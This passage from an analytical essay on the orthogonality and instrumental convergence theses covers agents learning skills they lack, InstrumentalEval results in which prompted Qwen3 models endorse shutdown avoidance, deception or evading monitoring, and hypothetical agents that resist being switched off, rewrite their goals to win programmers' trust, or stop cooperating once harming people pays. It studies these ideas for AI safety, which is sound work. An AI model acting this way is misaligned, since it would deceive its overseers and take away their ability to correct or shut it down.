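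Some systems improve themselves while doing other work. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes, repairs software and changes its own tools as it runs. It makes these changes to get the repair done, so this is closer to instrumental pressure than a search for better agents is.

ARC Prize observed something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that let it run its own code. Astra wrote different tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for moves and kept notes. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding its way. When it met obstacles that program couldn't handle, it added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

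These examples show that present systems can recognise a need and meet it. But Astra did so by building tools, which improved its game-playing without changing the underlying model. The harness also gave it somewhere to write and run programs, which made building tools an obvious step, and each tool served the game it was already playing. The experiment did not require Astra to give up immediate progress for a broader ability that might help later.

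In the simulated robot tests, the testers supplied the practice runs, so the models didn't have to decide whether practice was worth the delay. Even with practice, none of them learned to load the laundry. An agent can have the opportunity and a good reason to learn a skill and still fail to learn it.

### Testing language models for instrumental goals

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models more directly for the behaviour that Bostrom's convergence thesis predicts. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories, among them avoiding shutdown, self-replication, deception and evading monitoring. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used it to measure how much a short instruction changes the results.

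Hoscilowicz ended each scenario by instructing the model either to put completing its objective first and preserve its ability to act (the pro-instrumental ending), or to be transparent, comply with overrides and avoid behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown (the anti-instrumental ending). Another language model then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour. The tests used Qwen3, an openly available model, at 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each size came in a basic version, one trained to follow instructions and one trained for longer reasoning.

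| Qwen3 version | Instrumental responses, pro-instrumental ending | Instrumental responses, anti-instrumental ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B basic | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B instruction-following | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B basic | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B instruction-following | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The effect of the endings is far too large to be noise. Among the versions trained to follow instructions or reason, the larger models gave fewer instrumental responses under the anti-instrumental ending, but this difference is much less certain. Each percentage for these versions is out of 71 scored responses, so the fall from 4.2% to 2.8% means two responses instead of three. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. Some of the reduction came from refusals, which rose from 12.7% to 19.7% for the larger instruction-following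 model.

A sceptic could argue from these results that instrumental behaviour depends on the instructions and not on having a goal. A defender of the convergence thesis could answer that the endings changed the goal. A model whose goal is to finish a task and obey overrides has different reasons from one whose only goal is to finish the task, which is Thorstad's point about agents with several goals. The experiment can't settle which reading is right, but it does show that a few sentences from a developer can strongly influence what these models propose.

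We also don't know what the models would do with neither ending, since Hoscilowicz reports only the two conditions. The pro-instrumental ending is close to an instruction to produce the behaviour that the test counts, so a high rate under that ending doesn't measure an unprompted tendency. The models only wrote responses, and a model that describes how an AI might avoid shutdown may be continuing a familiar kind of story. It might not try to avoid shutdown if it had real controls.

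Avoiding shutdown, one of InstrumentalEval's six categories, corresponds to self-preservation on Bostrom's list, but none of the categories is about learning a missing skill. Even a score of 0% or 100% would not show whether a model takes opportunities to study.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would give an agent an unrelated goal, let it use some of its time or resources to learn a skill it lacks, and record whether it chooses to learn. None of the experiments above does all three.

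Researchers could start with many copies of one agent that is good at planning and coding but bad at persuasion. They would give the copies a wide variety of goals, without mentioning learning or improvement. Some copies would have access to a persuasion course that really changed their abilities, but taking it would use time they could have spent on their goals. The developers would retrain some of the copies in persuasion and leave the rest alone. The table gives invented average persuasion scores at the end of the experiment.

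| | No course available | Course available |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do nothing | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Developers retrain the agent | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Here the agents' own choices add 0.15 and the developers' training adds 0.30. Comparing only the agents at the start with those in the bottom right-hand corner would show a rise of 0.45, but not how much each cause contributed.

An agent might choose the persuasion course out of habit, even if the course wouldn't help it reach its goal. Models learn from human writing, which often praises study, and from people who may reward conscientious behaviour. The researchers would therefore need to include some goals for which persuasion is useless. If 60% of agents took the course when they needed a permit and 45% took it when they were counting sand, the goal would explain only 15 percentage points, and the other 45 could be habit.

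Making the course less worthwhile would help to show whether the agent learns for the sake of its goal or out of habit. An agent that learns for its goal should take the course less often as it gets longer, as a deadline approaches, or when a good lobbyist can be hired cheaply. An agent that studies out of habit might take it even when doing so means losing the permit. The researchers could also offer a course in coding, which the agent already does well. Choosing that course would show that the agent has a reason to improve, but would make its profile more uneven.

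A test of whether agents seek general capability would need to give them several gaps in their skills and enough time to close them. If an agent learned persuasion, obtained its permit and then stopped learning, that would support only the weaker claim that goals give agents reasons to learn particular skills.

The hardest part would be giving the agents final goals. A language model instructed to build a bridge may treat the instruction only as information about what its user wants, while its behaviour comes from tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers could instead train simple agents from scratch with different rewards, but the agents might learn goals other than the intended ones, as in Salib's example of keys and chests. Simple agents may also be unable to notice what they lack, in which case a negative result would be weak evidence about more capable ones.

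Training also makes the causes harder to tell apart. If a company rewards a model whenever it learns something useful, the model may later choose to learn for the sake of its goal, but the company gave it that disposition. The researchers could compare models trained with such rewards to models trained without them. If only the rewarded models took the course, developers would have created the pressure, even though the agents acted on it.

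## Whether orthogonality at a fixed profile misleads

Suppose a safety tester finds that the three-skill agent scores 0.2 in persuasion and has the goal of building as many bridges as possible. Her finding already shows that this combination is possible, as the orthogonality thesis implies, but the thesis doesn't imply that the agent will still be bad at persuasion next year. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would measure how often agents choose to learn skills they lack, so it matters what people take the thesis to imply in the meantime.

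### Possible, lasting and common

People can easily confuse three claims about goals and capability profiles:

- Fixed-profile orthogonality: almost any final goal can go with a given capability profile at one moment.
- Lasting orthogonality: almost any such pair can stay together in an agent that has the time and means to change.
- Statistical orthogonality: among agents that have had that time, knowing an agent's goal tells us nothing about its profile, so P(profile | goal) = P(profile).

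A pair that lasts must exist at each moment, so lasting orthogonality implies fixed-profile orthogonality. The reverse doesn't hold, because a pair can exist at one moment without lasting, just as ice can float only briefly in boiling water. Statistical orthogonality is a claim about how many agents of each kind there are, which we can't work out from a list of possible kinds.

An agent's pairing of a goal with a set of abilities can end because its abilities change or because its goal does. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is mainly about changes to the goal. In its example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he now wants nobody to be murdered. Arbital also accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents with some goals found it especially hard to keep pursuing them. But Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill wouldn't lead him to refuse a course in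 public speaking. Agents usually have a reason to protect their goals and no similar reason to keep their weaknesses, unless they fear, as Salib expects, that learning would put the goal at risk.

### The mind that wants to be stupid

Bostrom notes that some combinations of intelligence and goals might not last, because there may be "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves. His example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. At first, this mind is an example of fixed-profile orthogonality, since being intelligent doesn't rule out wanting to be stupid. But its intelligence helps it become stupid, so it stops being an intelligent mind with that desire.

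The example assumes that the mind can change itself and is in a hurry to do so. If its makers had prevented it from modifying its own code, it might stay highly intelligent indefinitely, with its goal unmet. A more patient mind might first make itself more intelligent so that it could build a machine to keep it stupid forever.

Readers disagree about how far the example weakens the thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* calls it Bostrom's original counterexample to his own thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assume that Bostrom wrote "more or less" to allow for paradoxes of this kind. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book. It argues that huge ranges of goals can't persist alongside huge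 ranges of intelligence, and that this defeats the thesis rather than merely qualifying it. But the point about persistence counts only against lasting orthogonality, because a goal and a level of intelligence that can't persist together may still coexist for a while. The article also doesn't estimate what proportion of these pairs are unstable, and a desire to be stupid is an unusual goal.

The bridge builder is a more ordinary case. Suppose it can make itself more persuasive. Its narrow profile may then not last, but this is harder to see because its goal is open-ended and has nothing to do with its own mind. It changes because a more persuasive agent would build more bridges, whereas the mind that wants to be stupid changes because its goal describes a different mind from the one it has.

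Many goals could give an agent a reason like the bridge builder's, so this kind of instability might affect far more agents. But it is also less certain, because the bridge builder could hire a lobbyist or decide that learning would take too long, whereas the mind that wants to be stupid can't get what it wants without changing its abilities.

### A hundred narrow agents

Goals and profiles can become correlated even if no agent changes its goal. In a hypothetical population of 100 narrow agents, 60 have open-ended goals and 40 have bounded ones. Half of the agents with open-ended goals become general, as do 5% of those with bounded goals.

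| | Became general | Stayed narrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Bounded goal | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Now 30 of the 32 general agents (94%) have open-ended goals, compared with 44% of the agents that stayed narrow. The correlation between having an open-ended goal and being general is 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But all four cells of the table contain agents, so every combination of goal type and generality is still possible.

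The correlation comes from the difference between 50% and 5%. Strong pressure on its own wouldn't produce it.

| Open-ended agents that become general | Bounded agents that become general | Total general agents | Share of general agents with open-ended goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 32 | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 60% |

In the bottom row, almost no agent stays narrow, so lasting orthogonality fails for narrow profiles. But 60% of the general agents have open-ended goals, exactly as in the original population, so goals and profiles are uncorrelated. Even if every goal favours general capability, statistical orthogonality survives unless some goals push agents harder than others. Critics of the convergence thesis have argued that some do.

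The correlation may also fade. Suppose that in every later period, half of the remaining narrow agents with open-ended goals become general, as do 5% of those with bounded goals. The share of general agents that have open-ended goals falls from 94% after one period to 87% after five and 70% after twenty. It returns to 60% once every agent is general. If agents with bounded goals instead finish their work and stop, few of them will become general and the correlation will remain.

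Developers could also weaken it. If they retrained half of the 68 narrow agents to be general, without regard to their goals, there would then be 66 general agents, of which 45 (68%) would have open-ended goals.

### Whether competition favours some goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online, predicts that competition will create a different correlation. It accepts that a brilliant agent devoted to paper clips is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect realistic training, self-modification and rivalry to produce one. As such an agent learned more physics, it would have to keep translating the everyday idea of a paper clip into its new understanding of the world. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid that work. If the two agents started at the same size and the extra work made the paper clip agent shrink by 1% a year relative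 to its rival, it would be 37% of the rival's size after a century.

The disadvantage might be much smaller, or zero. Arbital argues that an agent that wants paper clips can do science as well as a curious one if it understands that science leads to more paper clips. The essay replies that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as its understanding changes. It admits that an agent with a foolish goal might win early and shut out every rival, but argues that keeping control would still take a lot of thinking.

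A commenter gives ants as a counterexample, since they are very successful without much intelligence. The reply is that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true, but it implies that narrow agents can flourish for a very long time when nobody powerful wants what they have.

The essay contains no measurements, but it lists findings that would count against its view, such as self-modifying systems that keep arbitrary inherited goals, or agents with narrow targets that regularly beat agents built to improve their intelligence. Its forecast is speculative until someone looks for those results.

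### What the thesis was meant to cover

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can fairly say that it never ruled out any of these correlations. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, and first sets out to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Arbital likewise says that some possible agent exists for each achievable goal, not that every design suits every goal. But knowing that such agents are possible doesn't help predict which goals an actual agent will have.

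This fully answers anyone who thinks that 30 out of 32 refutes the thesis. It also means that the thesis is little help in predicting which AI systems to expect. If nearly all developers want AI that is safe for people, and such AI is no harder to build than any other kind, dangerous goals could be rare among advanced systems even though every such goal is possible. Whether either condition holds depends on engineering and incentives.

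The word "orthogonal" encourages confusion because people often use it in statistics to mean "uncorrelated". People also tend to stretch the thesis beyond what it claims. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* describes the usual story, in which a "dumb" AI with a silly goal becomes far more intelligent and keeps that goal. The story requires the goal to last through a great change in ability, and using it as a forecast also requires such goals to be reasonably likely. The mere possibility of a highly intelligent AI with a silly goal doesn't support either assumption.

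Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He says that a model asked to design a system for maximising paper clip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. If he is right, training on human writing makes some goals much more common than others among capable systems. Statistical orthogonality would then fail, though other kinds of agent would remain possible. He puts the probability of the suggestion at zero but reports no test, which seems overconfident. In Hoscilowicz's experiment, a short instruction led the Qwen3 models to propose or endorse behaviour such as deception or avoiding shutdown in most of their responses.

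Bostrom also intended the thesis to be used together with the instrumental convergence thesis, and Tarsney explains how the two fit. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek a certain thing, and being intelligent doesn't guarantee any particular goal, then before deploying an intelligent agent we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek that thing. If the thing is a skill the agent lacks, the tester already has reason to think the bridge builder may not stay narrow.

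But the warning is only as strong as the case for convergence. The combined theses also apply most to agents that are already very capable, while the tester is working with one whose capabilities are uneven.

### From narrow today to safe tomorrow

The tester would make a serious mistake if she approved the agent for five years because it was bad at persuasion on the day of the test. Even if her measurement was accurate, to extend it to later years she would also need evidence that the agent had too little to gain from learning persuasion or no means of learning it, and that nobody else would teach the agent.

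An agent with a good reason to stay narrow can suddenly lose that reason when its circumstances change. In the earlier trading example, the bridge builder needed 900 hours of work to make up for the time it spent learning to design if it could buy designs at a price of 1, but only 150 if it had no trading partners. An agent with 500 hours of work left after the course would therefore stay weak at design while its partners were in business, and start learning when they closed. Its goal would be the same throughout, and a test on the last day of trading wouldn't show that it was about to start learning.

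Bostrom gives a similar warning about good behaviour. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people while cooperation produces the most digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from harming people, it will stop cooperating, even though its goal is the same.

It would also be a mistake to assume that every narrow agent is about to become general. In the invented population, 68 of the 100 agents stayed narrow, including half of those with open-ended goals.

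### Would a more general agent question its goal?

The bridge builder's goal might change as its abilities broaden. Müller and Cannon raise this possibility in criticizing the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. That argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. Escaping control takes general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so a general intelligence presumably could too, and the thesis may not hold for it.

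Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with Omohundro's chess program. To become dangerous, the program must consider more than the board, including its electricity supply, its opponents' psychology and the chance that someone will switch it off. They call this widening its frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that can realise it can't win while switched off couldn't step back a little further and realise that some things matter more than winning. Any line between these two thoughts looks arbitrary to them.

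If they are right, instrumental pressure could undermine the goal that produces it. To become persuasive, the bridge builder has to learn why the councillors oppose the bridge. Once it understands their reasons, it might agree with them and stop wanting the bridge.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that there is a principled place to draw the line. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could, and sometimes might, reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by its present goal. An agent that wants paper clips and considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paper clips, and will usually keep pursuing paper clips.

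There are exceptions, such as a case Häggström imagines in which a more powerful AI captures the agent and threatens to destroy it and every paper clip the captor finds unless the agent adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent agrees, the captor will make and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paper clips. The agent compares the number of paper clips under each option and changes its goal.

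### Understanding a reason without acting on it

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility". If the phrase means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the killing would make no difference to its wins, the program will correctly conclude that the claim is false. More intelligence should make it better at rejecting false claims.

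If we give the words a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal, the program may accept the claim and still not care. It could recognise that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, for example, and go on as before because it cares only about Go. A barrister can explain the other side's case perfectly and still want to win. The bridge builder might understand the councillors' objections well enough to answer all of them, and that understanding would make it persuasive.

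This reply resembles David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom draws support from Hume's view but says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a mind so unlike ours that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

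Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation. They accept that this is possible, but they think its defenders need to argue for it, since Kant held that greater rationality brings both. Defenders of fixed-profile orthogonality need only one possible agent that understands the reasons against its goal and ignores them, since that is enough to show that the combination can exist. The possibility of such an agent is much weaker evidence about whether goals usually survive a long period of learning.

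Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this is partly because we are confused about what our final goals are, while a superintelligent AI would know its own final goals exactly. Such knowledge is plausible if designers wrote the agent's goal into a separate part of its program, but less so if the agent learned its goal in training. Salib argues that an agent of the second kind may be no better than we are at finding its goal among billions of parameters.

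The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an agent devoted to paper clips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, it had never simply wanted paper clips, but had wanted to make them until it found something worthier by a deeper standard. No change of goal could count as evidence against this answer. Häggström concedes that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. Whichever description of the agent is right, the tester would face the same problem, since an agent that used to build bridges would now be doing something else.

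### If there are moral truths

The objection would be stronger if there were moral truths that no intelligent agent could ignore. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know mathematical truths and truths about what is possible, and that if it could work those out, it could work out moral truths too. Häggström thinks this would change an agent's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them must act on them. The comparison with mathematics supports only the second condition. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström is sceptical that they all hold but doesn't rule it out.

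A philosopher could also define "intelligence" so that no agent with an unreasonable goal counted as intelligent. As Arbital points out, this would not change what an agent that wanted paper clips could build.

### Where a changing agent might settle

A more capable agent might change its goal for reasons unrelated to morality. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a hypothetical agent that makes itself more intelligent to produce more paper clips. It becomes clever enough to see that its programmers will probably switch it off. They won't believe a promise to consider their welfare, because an agent that cares only about paper clips would break the promise as soon as it was safe to. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes equal weight, expecting to produce more paper clips that way than if it kept its old goal. The new goal results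 from intelligence the agent acquired to serve the old one.

Häggström suggests picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals, and asking where it could come to rest. Orthogonality suggests that it could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent had to follow the same moral truths, there might be only one resting place. The number of resting places could also be somewhere in between, or the goal might never settle. A capability profile can be pictured as a moving point too. The bridge builder's goal may have stopped changing while its skill at persuasion is still improving.

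The number of final goals an agent could stably hold may depend on its rivals. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an agent far more powerful than everyone else can keep whatever goal it has. An agent that has to deal with a few powerful others will probably alter its goal somewhat to win their trust or resist their threats. If many equally matched agents compete and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, each may have to give up nearly everything it originally wanted, and the survivors could end up with almost the same goal.
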